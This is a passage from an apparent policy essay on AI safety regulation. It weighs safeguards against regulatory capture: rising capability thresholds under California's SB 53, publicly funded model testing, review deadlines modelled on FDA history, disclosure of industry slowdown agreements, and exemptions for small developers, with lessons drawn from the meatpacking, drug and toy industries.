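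The danger Callander describes is theoretical, and no American AI law yet contains such a test. The industry is also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed over liability, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have opposed rules that Anthropic supported. Callander considers a divided industry the best outcome, because competing lobbyists give legislators more information. He advises deciding early which agency will be in charge, before companies are powerful enough to choose a friendly one. This conflicts with the usual advice to wait until the dangers are clearer.

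### Safeguards and what they give up

Older industries suggest several ways to stop safety rules from protecting incumbents, but most of them make the rules less safe.

One option is to raise the threshold as technology improves. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, though only the legislature can change them. A rising threshold keeps the law focused on the leading labs. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2032, when many more companies can train one like it. Raising the threshold therefore makes sense only for dangers that society learns to defend against.

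If the government paid for tests, developers would avoid most of the fixed cost. In the earlier example, tests for five to ten developers, each with four models a year, would cost $60 million to $120 million, which a government could afford. The meatpackers' history shows the risk that Congress will provide too little money, leaving some models to wait for a tester or go without one. A right to buy a test at cost, which small packers lacked, would shorten the queue, but developers who used it would bear the expense again.

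A deadline would limit the harm from slow approval. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected by a set deadline. Congress ended that default in 1962 because it could let a drug onto the market before anyone had finished examining it. A deadline could also let an AI model out before its review was finished, which would be more serious for an open model because its developer could not withdraw it. A compromise would be to set a firm deadline for closed models and allow longer for open ones. That would be safer, but it would put open-weight developers at a further disadvantage.

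When companies agree to slow down, Congress could require them to publish their notices and could end each exemption after a fixed period. Rivals could then challenge an agreement that harmed them. But attackers might learn from the notices which dangerous abilities the labs had found, so some details would have to stay secret.

Easing the rules for small producers is the most familiar safeguard, and the $500 million threshold already does this. It is riskier for AI than it was for toys, because millions of people can copy an exempt developer's model, while the toy relief covered only small batches, so a dangerous toy could hurt few children. Congress still required outside tests for the worst toy hazards. An AI law could likewise spare small developers the annual plans and quarterly summaries but require publicly funded tests of their most capable models for a short list of catastrophic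 abilities. These tests would miss any danger that nobody had thought to list.
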